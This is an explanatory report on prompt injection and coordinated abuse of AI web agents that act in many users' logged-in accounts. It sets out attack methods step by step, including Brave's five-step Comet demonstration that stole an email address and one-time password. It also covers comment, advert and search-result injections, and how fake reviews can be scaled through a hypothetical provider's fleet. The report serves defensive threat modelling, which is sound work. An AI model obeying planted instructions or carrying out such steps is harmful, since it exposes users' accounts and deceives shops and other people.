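# Security risks of autonomous web agents operated at scale across many user accounts

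## Web agents, logged-in sessions and prompt injection

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a person's request. Someone might ask one to find a cheaper electricity tariff or chase a refund, and the agent often works inside accounts where that person is already logged in. The company that runs or supplies the agent is its provider, and all the agents that one provider has running for its users form a fleet. An attacker who tricks one person's agent can harm that person's accounts, which is called a single-user injection. An attacker can also use a fleet for coordinated abuse, acting through many people's agents towards a common end. How far an attacker gets in either case depends a good deal on how agents read pages and on what a logged-in browser lets them do.

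### The agent loop and the products built on it

A web agent works in a loop. Software around a language model captures the current page as text, a screenshot or both, and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a button, filling in a field or opening another address. The software performs the action in the browser and sends the model the resulting page. The loop runs until the model outputs a question for the user or a statement that the task is complete. Text from every page visited becomes part of the input from which the model generates its next action.

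Providers sell this loop in three main forms, and the important difference for security is whose browser the agent works in. An extension adds the agent to the user's existing browser, with their accounts open in it. OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome gained the ability to act in October 2026. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes its Work mode, which can take these actions in open tabs, from its Chat mode, which only reads them. The extension has 8 million users according to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), though that figure includes people who never let it act. Anthropic offers a similar extension, Claude in Chrome. Meta released one for its Muse agent and counted 200,000 users in November, according to Infobae's *Meta lanzó una extensión de Chrome* (2026). Muse can use any site where the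 person is already signed in, so Meta advises people to first sign out of accounts they don't want it to access.

Other agents are built into the browser. Google's auto browse in Chrome fills in forms, compares prices and makes reservations. On December 4, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was extending the feature to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India. The more expensive plans allow 20 or 200 tasks a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device*. Perplexity, an AI search company, built its agent into its own browser, Comet.

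OpenAI also runs agents in browsers on its own machines. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work keeps its own cookies and does not use the tabs, saved passwords or sign-ins on the user's device. A task can continue after the user closes the computer.

Some products covered in the security research no longer exist. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set August 9, 2026 as the last day of Atlas, its macOS browser with ChatGPT built in, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser is gone. The company also withdrew ChatGPT agent, an earlier hosted product, in favour of ChatGPT Work, as Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent (Now ChatGPT Work)* (2026) notes. OpenAI closed Atlas for commercial reasons. James Sun of OpenAI said that persuading people to change browser was harder than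 adding the features to the one they already used, as BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reports. The change brought the agent closer to the browser in which people stay logged in to their everyday accounts.

### Sessions and the same-origin policy

A website recognises a logged-in visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data that the site gives the browser after the person enters the password and, if required, a second factor. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, and the site treats any request with a valid cookie as the account owner's. This logged-in state is called a session, and while it lasts, neither a person nor an agent working in that browser needs the password again.

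Providers have made some effort to keep passwords away from the model. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user types credentials into a separate form that passes them directly to the remote browser, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. But the session then persists for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck wrote in its report on the feature, which OpenAI's documentation had excluded shortly before, that "The password is not the problem". Anthropic's desktop app instead has a built-in browser that offers to import cookies from the user's usual browser. Anthropic says that every site on the list starts out selected, so a user who accepts the default hands over all the listed sessions at once.

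The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, protects one site's session from another site. *On the Content Security Policy Violations due to the Same-Origin Policy* (2016) defines an origin as the combination of scheme (HTTP or HTTPS, for instance), host and port number. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. A script from one origin cannot read the content of a page from another, even when one page embeds the other in a frame. If a person has a bank's site open in one tab and a hostile page in another, the hostile page's scripts therefore cannot read the account balance.

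The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user, who can read an account number in one tab and type it into another. A web agent can do the same, because it reads both pages and the browser treats its typing as the user's own. If a hostile page can steer the agent, the agent can copy the number across. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, describe such a browser as an automated channel between origins. In their benchmark, existing products frequently moved data in violation of the policy, during harmless tasks as well as under attack. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) lists four zones that need to be separated: the agent's conversation and local state, the servers that run the model, the individual websites, and the wider internet.

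Stopping agents from moving data between origins would block some useful tasks and still miss some attacks. One of OpenAI's own examples of a useful task is tracking a package, which requires the agent to take details from an email account to a tracking site. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in browser agents, describes a case within a single social network, where a direct message instructs the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile. Both fields belong to the same origin, so a check at the boundary between origins would not detect the leak.

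### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A hijacked agent is one that carries out an attacker's goal with its user's access.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of text, and computes its answer from the whole sequence. Database software can send commands and data separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee. A provider can place markers around the page's text and train the model to disregard orders between them, but the training produces only a tendency, which sometimes fails. An agent also cannot ignore everything on a page that resembles an instruction,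 because it has to follow a form's directions to fill the form in.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists, among other protections, reinforcement learning against malicious instructions and classifiers that scan incoming content. These make a hijack less likely. But in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) call defence within the model an arms race and point out that OpenAI itself expects prompt injection to remain a problem.

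Brave, a browser company, published a clear single-user case in August 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, had found that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, Comet passed part of that page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Their demonstration began with a comment on the discussion site Reddit that contained concealed instructions. It then ran as follows:

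1. A user opened the post in Comet and clicked the button for a summary.
2. The agent read the comment and followed the instructions in it. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
3. It began a login to that Perplexity account, which caused Perplexity to email a one-time password.
4. It opened Gmail, where the user had an active session, and read the one-time password.
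5. It posted the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

The user did nothing after the first click. The attacker did not control Reddit, Perplexity or Gmail, and did not need a script from one site to read another, because the agent connected them by visiting each in turn. The one-time password gave no protection because the same agent could read the mailbox that received it. Brave, which builds a competing assistant, had a commercial interest in the result, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. The demonstration involved one account, but the attacker did not need to know whose it was, so another Comet user who summarised the same post could have exposed their agent to the same instructions.

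### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in or added AI assistant) to see how widespread the underlying vulnerabilities were. They tested the latest stable versions by hand in late January and early February 2026. They put statements, such as which animals a fictional Alice likes, on pages across two domains, then asked each assistant questions that revealed whether it had read an embedded frame, another tab or hidden text. They also asked it to type into a page, first with a direct request from the user and then with an instruction to do whatever the page said. They reported Atlas's Agent Mode and ordinary chat separately because the two behaved quite differently.

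| Browser and assistant | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types when the user asks | Types when the page instructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse | No |
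| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four products (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could both read content from another origin in an embedded frame and type into a page, which gives an attacker a way to obtain data and send it out. Edge's assistant could read other tabs freely but could not type, so an attacker could not send data out that way. Firefox gave its model only the outer page's text, and only after the user clicked to ask for a summary.

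The only working proof of concept was on Atlas in Agent Mode, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner got an outer page to steal content from a frame inside it, and a frame to steal content from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because many pages contain third-party advertisements in frames, whereas sites with private content often refuse to load inside other sites' pages or show nothing personal when they do.

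The researchers had no working injection for the other three products. The models refused, in some cases citing a rule against following instructions in web content. The test was deliberately crude, and the researchers did not try to develop a better one, so these refusals are weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker. OpenAI declined the Atlas report because it did not include a complete, end-to-end injection. This limits what the result shows about how easily an attacker could take control of the agent, but it does not affect the finding about what the agent can reach afterwards.

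Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could both read a password that the page displayed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in a page and in frames from other origins, which the researchers considered the most dangerous ability an agent might have. When asked near the end of the experiments what animals Alice liked, Comet listed seven from past conversations and pages. A false statement on a hostile site could enter such a memory without prompt injection.

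### What providers have fixed since

Brave reported the Comet flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later. Brave found that fix incomplete, then on August 13 judged the flaw fixed. After publishing on August 20, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported the problem a second time. Several research groups disclosed further Comet flaws by October, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the subject closely, could not tell from Brave's October post whether the vendors had fixed the newer flaws. In the Washington tests a few months later, Comet refused the crude page instruction, which suggests some improvement in the model, but it still read across origins.

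Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* reports that Atlas had incorporated several of Brave's recommendations, but Atlas was still the product on which the Washington attack worked. Atlas has since shut down. One of its successors, the ChatGPT extension, now acts inside signed-in Chrome tabs, and the early 2026 results don't show whether the same attack would work there. Chrome's auto browse was only days old when the researchers tested it, so their result applies to its first release.

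The most visible change is in permissions. By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before it opens a new website, and it is designed to ask again before a payment or another step that is hard to reverse. The extension also asks about new sites. Such a permission request would have interrupted the Comet attack when the agent turned to Gmail, unless the user had already allowed Gmail for an earlier task. Users can also set the cloud browser to allow every site, though OpenAI advises against it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that permission requests can provide much protection, because earlier research on browser warnings found that people often fail to notice them and, when they see many, get used to clicking through.

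## Drawing up a threat model for agents that act in many accounts

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how, and what each attack would achieve. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has begun to apply the method to browser agents. A W3C talk describes it as a cycle of defining the system, identifying threats and the resulting attacks, choosing responses, and continuing to check that the model still holds. W3C's draft *Threat Modeling Guide* uses similar questions about who or what is involved and what can go wrong. A provider with a large fleet of agents first has to decide what "many accounts" means, because the phrase covers two different problems.

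### One person's accounts and many people's accounts

One person may have an email account, a bank account and several shop accounts open in the same browser. In the Comet attack, the agent used a user's Gmail session to give an attacker access to the same user's Perplexity account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that in such a browser the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

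"Many accounts" can also mean accounts that belong to many people. An attacker might enter only one account per person, all at the same shop, and still affect 100,000 people.

A provider can solve either problem without solving the other. If its agents never carry data from one website to another, a hostile product listing could still cause every agent that reads it to post a review on the shop where the listing appears. If the provider instead gives its users a wide mixture of models, so that one injection hijacks only a few agents, each of those agents could still copy its user's bank details to the attacker.

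### Single-user injection and coordinated abuse

The damage that one attack does across a fleet depends largely on correlated failure, in which many agents fail on the same input because they share a model, prompt or component. *MUZZLE* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, notes that web agents from several companies have the same basic design. But according to *Harness Matters* (2026), findings about attacks often apply only to the agents tested, and attacks that make imperceptible changes to text or images work only on the model they were designed for. Every agent in a single fleet may run that model, so one such attack could still affect them all.

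| | Single-user injection | Coordinated abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | To take one person's money, data or account | To produce an effect that needs many accounts, or to collect a little from each |
| Reach | The accounts that one person's agent can use | The accounts of every user whose agent meets the attack and fails |
| Need to tailor the attack | Sometimes high, since a valuable target can repay study of their habits | Low for each victim, but the attack has to suit the fleet's model and a common task |
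| Correlated failure | Makes no difference, because one failure is enough | Largely determines how many accounts the attacker gets |
| Visibility to each victim | Often high afterwards, as with missing money or a changed password | Often low, as with one extra review or message |
| Total harm | Limited by what one person has | Grows with the number of agents, and can fall on people who use no agent |

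The columns overlap. The Reddit comment in the Comet demonstration could have caught one user or a thousand. A thousand thefts would have been a campaign, meaning a set of attacks by one attacker on different users, although each theft would have been worth committing on its own. Other campaigns consist of actions that have value only together, and a provider that scores risk account by account will easily overlook such campaigns.

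### Harms that exist only in aggregate

Four hundred five-star reviews from genuine accounts could lift a poor product to the top of a shop's results, though a single review does very little. This harms other shoppers and rival sellers. The people whose accounts posted the reviews lose almost nothing and have little reason to complain even if they notice.

Messages also add up across accounts. Three odd messages from one account look like a mistake, but 10,000 accounts sending three each would send 30,000, and many recipients would know the sender. Agents might also each order one unit of the same €15 item. Every user can return it, but a small seller might have to ship and refund 5,000 units, or run out of stock before its busiest weekend.

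Polls and petitions often allow one vote per account, on the assumption that each vote is one person's choice. A hijacked agent can cast one vote from each account it uses without exceeding the limit, so the count looks correct even though the account holders didn't choose those votes.

Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* reports that Google searched an archive of the public web for text written to manipulate AI systems and found that some of it was meant to promote particular websites. Such promotion is worthwhile only if many systems read the text.

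Permission requests are poorly suited to preventing these harms. An agent that asks before making a payment may not ask before casting a vote or posting a review. When it does ask, the user has no way to know that thousands of other people are seeing the same request.

### The procedure

A provider can build its threat model in five steps.

1. **List the assets.** Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, a study of web agents that work in teams, count saved passwords, cookies and other live session data among the sensitive items in a user's browser. A fleet has further assets that no single user owns. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, point to memory that several users or services share, where an attacker who writes once can influence many later tasks. The honesty of reviews and polls belongs on the list too, as does the provider's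 standing with websites, which might respond to one campaign by blocking the whole fleet.

2. **List the parties and what each can change.** The main ones are the user, the provider, the website and the supplier of any outside component. People who use no agent belong here as possible victims. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by the rules that bind the agents: one organisation governs all of them, several organisations agree on common rules, or the agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A fleet of web agents fits the first description and the last. Its provider can change the model for every user, but cannot make a shop take down a listing.

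3. **Record what each party can see.** A user sees one set of accounts. A website sees all activity on its own pages and none elsewhere. The provider may see its agents' actions on every site, depending on which records it keeps.

4. **State the attacker's starting powers.** Malla and Siby's attacker controls the content of pages that the agent may visit, but has no access to the user's machine and cannot alter the agent's code or standing instructions. *Mind the Web* (2025) makes a similar assumption, on the ground that attackers seldom have access to a victim's agent. The assumption is sound for other people's agents, but an attacker can also open an account and get an agent of their own, so a model for a fleet has to include both cases.

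5. **Define success.** In Malla and Siby's tests, an attack succeeds if protected information reaches the attacker, or if the agent ends up in a state that the attacker intended, within a time limit. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an agent that meets the attack does what the attacker wants. For coordinated abuse the definition also needs a number of accounts and a period, such as 300 reviews within a week. A success rate of 1% may reassure an individual user, but if 40,000 agents meet the attack, the attacker gets 400 of them.

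### Four routes to many accounts

The simplest way for an attacker to reach many agents is through content that many of them read, such as a popular discussion, a product listing or an email to a long list of addresses. The attacker needs only the ability to publish or send this content, and then waits for agents to come across it during ordinary tasks. The number of agents exposed depends on how many users request tasks that lead to it.

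An attacker who compromises a shared component gains access to something that many agents or websites use. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) examines this risk on websites that use WebMCP, a standard that lets a page offer tools for an agent to call, such as a catalogue search. Advertising and analytics scripts from outside companies often run in the same origin as the site's own code, and the specification sets no explicit boundary between them. A compromised script can therefore reach the same tools as the site's own code, and its supplier may have it running on many sites. Providers also depend on outside components. Deng and colleagues compare the danger to a supply-chain problem, because a compromised tool can cause harmful actions even when the model's output looks harmless.

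An attack can spread between accounts when a hijacked agent passes the attacker's instructions to other people's agents through email, direct messages or shared documents. Trail of Bits demonstrated some of the conditions for this on Instagram. A direct message caused an agent to collect a user's contact names or parts of their messages, and the researchers noted that an agent with a suitable tool could send the data out through Instagram's chat. They did not test whether a second user's agent would then obey a message from the first, which is the step that distinguishes spread from an ordinary leak.

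An attacker-run agent is one that the attacker operates directly, using stolen or fake accounts, instead of hijacking someone else's agent. *Broken Gates* (2026) models this attacker as a financially motivated person who uses browser agents to get past websites' checks for automated visitors. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not help, because the harmful instruction comes from the agent's user. *Harness Matters* makes the same distinction between user-side attacks, in which the user's goal is harmful, and web-side attacks, in which a page misleads the agent.

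Attackers can combine these routes. Someone with 50 attacker-run agents could use them to post the content that then hijacks thousands of others.

### An invented provider with one million users

A hypothetical provider, Marlow, runs agents that shop online and handle email for one million people. On average, each user has connected one mailbox and three shop accounts, so the agents can act in four million accounts. Every agent runs the same model with the same standing instructions. The agents get prices from an outside supplier's comparison tool, and they ask the user before placing any order above €50.

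Marlow's users can check their own orders and sent mail. A shop can examine every order and review on its site, but may not be able to tell which came from Marlow's agents. The supplier sees price requests but not the purchases that follow. Only Marlow can compare what users asked for with what their agents did across all these sites, provided it keeps the records and its privacy rules allow it to search them.

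| Route | What the attacker needs first | What might happen | Who might notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared content | A seller's account on one large shop | Agents that compare kettles post praise for the attacker's kettle | Marlow, from reviews that no user requested |
| Compromised component | Control of the comparison tool | Agents on many sites send their orders to one overpriced seller | Marlow, from a sudden shift in where agents buy |
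| Spread between accounts | An email that hijacks one agent | The agent writes to the user's contacts, some of whom also use Marlow | Marlow, from similar messages leaving many mailboxes |
| Attacker-run agents | Stolen or newly opened Marlow accounts | Agents post reviews or buy up stock on the attacker's orders | The shop or Marlow, from accounts that behave alike |

The kettle listing shows how the steps fit together. The attacker wants 300 good reviews in a week and starts with only a seller's account. Over the week, 40,000 of Marlow's agents open the listing at a steady pace and 1% of them post the review, so the attacker gets 400 reviews and succeeds. Each affected user could find one unrequested kettle review, if they looked. The shop has 400 reviews from established accounts with real purchase histories, which it might treat as signs of an honest reviewer. Marlow, however, has 400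 task records in which the user asked for a comparison and the agent wrote a review. If Marlow notices the mismatch after two days and stops the agents from posting, the attacker gets about 114 reviews and fails by the model's definition, though the affected accounts still need attention.

The €50 limit protects an individual user from a large unwanted purchase, but it would not stop 10,000 hijacked agents from each ordering a €12 item from the same seller. The seller would take €120,000, and no agent would have to ask its user for permission.

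The routes also expose different people. The listing affects only users who want a kettle, whereas the comparison tool could affect anyone who shops through Marlow, whichever site they use. A malicious email spreads from users to their contacts. Agents run by attackers may harm none of Marlow's honest users, but they would harm the shops, which might blame Marlow.

### How far the published threat models reach

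Trail of Bits' threat model of January 2026 stops at one user. Besides its four zones, it names four ways in which data can wrongly cross from one zone to another:

- INJECTION brings untrusted content into the conversation.
- CTX_IN brings in private data from a website.
- REV_CTX_IN carries data from the conversation back into a website, for example by logging the user in.
- CTX_OUT sends data from the conversation to the outside.

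Combinations of these describe whole attacks. INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaks the conversation, and adding CTX_IN also lets the attacker steal data from sites where the user is logged in. In another demonstration, INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN silently logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information.

This scheme works well for tracing what a hijacked agent can do in one browser, but it doesn't account for the number of browsers. That omission affects one of the remedies Trail of Bits proposes, which would let an agent whose conversation contains material from a single origin send requests only to that origin. The rule blocks many thefts, but if an agent had visited only the shop with the kettle listing, it could still post the review there.

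*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) covers more kinds of attack. Playtech reports that its taxonomy contains 20, of which the researchers built 18 and tested 14 on four leading models from different companies. They included older web tricks as well as prompt injection, and concluded that traditional threats can return in a stronger form when page content influences an agent. Playtech's examples include a deceptive button and a page that falsely asks the user to log in again. Each of these attacks involves one page and one visiting agent. A provider could use the taxonomy to list what an attacker might put in shared content, but would also have to estimate how many agents are likely to encounter it.

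The title of *From Monoliths to Swarms* suggests a wider scope than the paper has. Malla and Siby's swarm is a team of agents that serves one user: a dispatcher, a credential manager and five specialists. They identify seven weaknesses of such teams:

- more points at which hostile content can enter
- too much trust between agents
- a partial view of the task for each agent
- attacks that an adversary can split into harmless-looking parts
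- poor coordination
- loss of meaning as agents summarise for one another
- delegation that goes round in circles

The researchers sort the resulting attacks into five classes with 13 patterns and test some of them against both a team and a single agent. One attack, which traps two agents in a loop of delegating to each other until the run crashes, cannot work on a single agent. It succeeded in 80% of attempts on average against teams using three of the four models tested, but the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted it.

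Two parts of this work do apply to a fleet. An attacker can divide an attack among several agents in one team so that no single step looks abnormal, and coordinated abuse does the same across accounts. The tests also show that an attack's success can depend heavily on settings that a whole fleet may share. Stricter standing instructions cut the attack success rate against one model from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly, so Marlow would learn little about its own exposure from another provider's result.

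In December 2025, OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of software security risks, published one for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Part of it covers risks that extend beyond one user. Several of its ten entries correspond to the routes above. Goal hijack (ASI01) covers the effect of shared content on an agent, supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) cover compromised components, and insecure communication between agents (ASI07) covers one means of spread. Cascading failures (ASI08) come closest to the problem of scale. Adversa AI, a security company, quotes OWASP's definition of the entry as the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", across agents, sessions or workflows. SC Media reports that the symptoms include cross-tenant spread, which is spread between customers who have separate shares of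 a common service.

The ten entries still don't fully fit agents that act in many accounts. In a cascade, a fault spreads from one place to another, but 400 agents that read the same listing each fail separately. None of the entries is specifically about agents run by attackers, either. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the similar-sounding term "rogue agents" (ASI10) for agents that pursue their own aims.

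Deng and colleagues go further towards a model of many users. They divide threats into six groups, according to whether the attacker works through prompts, the environment, memory, tools, the model itself or communication between agents, and describe how each grows when agents belong to different parties. Their survey describes how harm could spread but does not estimate how many accounts a particular attack would reach. Reid and colleagues also consider failures across populations of agents and identify who could act on each. But they write mainly for organisations that deploy agents and do not directly analyse interactions between consumers' agents, so Marlow would have to work out for itself what happens when one user's agent emails another's.

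## Tracing how one source can reach many agents

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between how many AI applications an attack can reach and how much power the attacker needs beforehand. An attacker can publish instructions for agents on a new website in an afternoon, but few agents will visit it. A popular site has many visitors but is usually much harder to break into. Comment sections and advertising slots weaken the trade-off because they let outsiders place content on popular sites without breaking in. Compromised components can also weaken it.

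### Comments

The simplest case is a comment under an article. For *Mind the Web* (June 2025), researchers built a travel site, City-Explorer, where visitors could log in and comment on European cities. They posted hostile instructions as comments, some typed and some inside images, then gave four agents ordinary tasks such as summarising the page.

| Agent | Where its browser runs | What the planted instructions made it do |
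|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | In the user's own browser, as an extension | Join a video call with the camera on, send out a saved Facebook login, post a false confession of theft on Twitter |
| Browser Use | In a fresh browser on the user's computer | Send a system file to the attacker |
| OpenOperator | On a remote machine that saves nothing | Reload a page until the browser crashed |
| OpenAI Operator | On a remote machine that can keep logins | Post an embarrassing comment, leave for another site, give a false summary |

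The paper's success rates of 80% to 100% come from only one of these agents, Browser Use, which ran on several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each attack was tried 20 times on each model. Attacks that stopped the task or sent the agent to another site worked in 90% to 100% of attempts, and attacks that sent out a file or posted on social media worked in 80% to 100%. The simpler attacks usually worked across models with the same wording, while the harder ones sometimes needed small changes.

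The researchers describe individual demonstrations for the other three agents. The results are therefore good evidence that one comment could hijack the same software running on different models of that period, but weaker evidence that a comment written for Do Browser would also work on Operator.

The same comment could have different effects even on users of the same product. The video call worked only if the user had already allowed the calling site to use the camera, and the Facebook theft needed a password saved in the browser. Operator usually asked before it posted anything, but it posted the embarrassing comment without asking after the user told it to handle the whole task while they went for coffee. It might have asked for permission if another user had given it a more limited task.

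City-Explorer belonged to the researchers, so nobody moderated the comments. On a busy forum, a moderator might delete a hostile comment within an hour, but agents could read it and act on it before then.

### Advertisements

One advertising order can place the same text on many unrelated sites, including sites that don't allow comments. The attacker may also be able to choose who sees it. *Mind the Web* gives the example of ads aimed at a particular bank's customers, who are more likely than others to be logged in to the bank's site.

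*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) tested how agents respond to a malicious ad. The attacker knew nothing about the agent's model, its software or the user's task, and could use only text, images and a link. The researchers used their own ad server to insert a pop-up ad into the pages of two existing benchmarks, VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The ad presented clicking as necessary for the agent's task, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked.

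The table gives the share of VisualWebArena tasks in which a basic agent clicked the ad. All nine results come from the same ad. The page outline is the text version of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers.

| Model | Page outline | Outline and screenshot | Screenshot with labelled elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 | 38% | 67% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 | 31% | 67% | 40% |

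How an agent received the page mattered about as much as which model it ran on. A provider that runs one model with one kind of input might find its whole fleet near the top or bottom of this range. In OSWorld's browser tasks, agents on GPT-4o clicked 80% to 86% of the time, while UI-TARS, a much smaller model built for operating screens, clicked 22% of the time. When the researchers warned agents about this specific attack in their instructions, about half of the attempts still succeeded.

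The ad rarely stopped an agent from finishing its work. Given the outline and screenshot, GPT-4o completed 46% of its tasks with the ad present and 45% without it. A user who checked only the final result would have had no reason to suspect anything.

A click is only the first step of an attack. It takes the agent to a page where the attacker controls everything the agent reads, and Wang and colleagues expected the remaining steps to be easier. They measured only clicks, so their 94% is not a rate of stolen data or hijacked accounts. They also bought no advertising space, so no ad network had a chance to reject the ad.

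At least one advertiser has tried to get past that kind of check. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page found in December 2025 that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. If ad networks leave the decision to a model with the same weakness as the agents, one hostile text could pass the review and then hijack the agents that read the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in real use.

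### Search results and pages that look different to agents

People who ask an agent to find a shop often let it choose the website, and its choice depends on search results and what the pages say about themselves. Unit 42 found a fake site for a well-known betting company whose footer, which few people read, contained a visible statement to AI systems that the site was the only trusted source. Another site, for a spa, had hidden text instructing AI systems to write only favourable reviews of it.

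Google found similar promotional text in its own search of the web, and automated marketing software appears to have produced some of it. If a software supplier adds the same text to all its customers' sites, many businesses could publish instructions for agents without having written them.

An attack on search results takes effect earlier than a hostile comment. If an AI search tool accepts the betting site's claim, every agent that relies on the tool may go to the wrong site, which can then collect a deposit without giving the agent further instructions. Unit 42 graded its cases by the attacker's aim, which it could see from the text, because it had little evidence of whether such text worked.

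The spa's text also shows how a page can look different to agents and people. A page can hide text through its styling, keep it in code that the browser doesn't display, or add it after the page has loaded. An agent that works only from screenshots will miss instructions in the page's code, and one that works only from the code will miss instructions drawn inside an image. A defender who looks only for hidden text will miss many of these instructions, because visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%.

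A website can also treat AI agents differently from human visitors. Google found a site that tried to lure AI readers to a separate page of endless text, probably to waste their resources. A more dangerous site could recognise agents when they connect and send a hostile version of the page only to them. Someone investigating a complaint in an ordinary browser would then see nothing wrong.

### Guardio's argument about one widely used model

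Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* quotes the security company Guardio's claim that scammers no longer have to trick millions of people because "they only need to break one AI model". Guardio drew this general conclusion from tests in August 2025, described in its *Scamlexity*, that mainly examined one AI browser, Comet.

Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* describes three of the tests. In the first, the researchers built a fake Walmart site, opened it in Comet and asked for an Apple Watch. Comet completed the purchase and handed over payment details, despite an odd logo and the wrong web address. In the second, they sent themselves an email made to look like it came from the bank Wells Fargo, and Comet followed its link and entered a username and password on a phishing site. In the third, hidden text on a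 page led Comet to download a file. The Hacker News' *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025) describes how Guardio put such instructions in a fake version of the CAPTCHA checks that websites use to tell people from bots.

The fake shop and the bank email relied on ordinary fraud and contained no hidden instructions. Training a model to ignore orders in web pages might not have helped, because Comet was doing what the user had asked, but on fraudulent sites.

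However, the researchers opened the fake shop themselves and sent the email to their own account. A real scammer would first have to bring agents to the shop, for instance through an advertisement or a search result, and would lose some potential victims at that stage.

Once agents reach a malicious source, those running on the same product are the most likely to fail in the same way. Even then, the effect can vary with each user's sessions and permissions and with how much freedom the request gives the agent, as it did for Do Browser and Operator in 2025.

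How well an attack carries over from one task to another depends on how much the attacker wants the agent to do. The single ad in *AdInject* worked across a whole benchmark of tasks, but the attacker needed only a click. A fake shop can take payment only from agents that are shopping. In *Mind the Web*, Operator was much harder to push into a damaging action when the user had asked only for a summary.

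An attack is less certain to keep working when the model changes. In Wang and colleagues' VisualWebArena tests, moving from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 raised the click rate for two kinds of input and left it the same for the third. In OSWorld's browser tasks, Claude 3.7 clicked less often with all three. A provider that replaces its model therefore changes the exposure of all its agents, and may not know whether that exposure has risen or fallen until it repeats the tests. The developers of all these models have since released several newer generations, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to current products.

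Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* warns that scammers could also adapt, using an agent's running commentary on its own reasoning to improve a scam until the agent accepts it. Anyone can get an account with a popular product, so a scammer could do this in private before trying the scam on any victim.

Guardio's argument therefore holds best for one product, while its model stays the same, and for users whose tasks lead their agents to the scam. The "millions" are the product's users, and a particular scam would reach only some of them.

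### Names that models invent

In July 2026, Spira and colleagues published a study of an attack that starts with an ordinary mistake by a coding assistant's model. A programmer asks the assistant to download a project from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and gives only the project's name. The full address also contains the owner's name, which the model usually gets right for old, famous projects but may invent for new ones. If an attacker has already registered the invented name and put a project there, the assistant downloads the attacker's files and reads any instructions in them.

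The researchers first sent such requests to six models without a search tool, 100 times for each of 15 projects. For ten popular projects from 2025, the models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers on average, and in 53 of the 60 project-model pairs, the model never gave the right one. For five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models gave the wrong address in 0.9% of answers. The paper's abstract gives a different figure for downloads from GitHub, "up to 85%".

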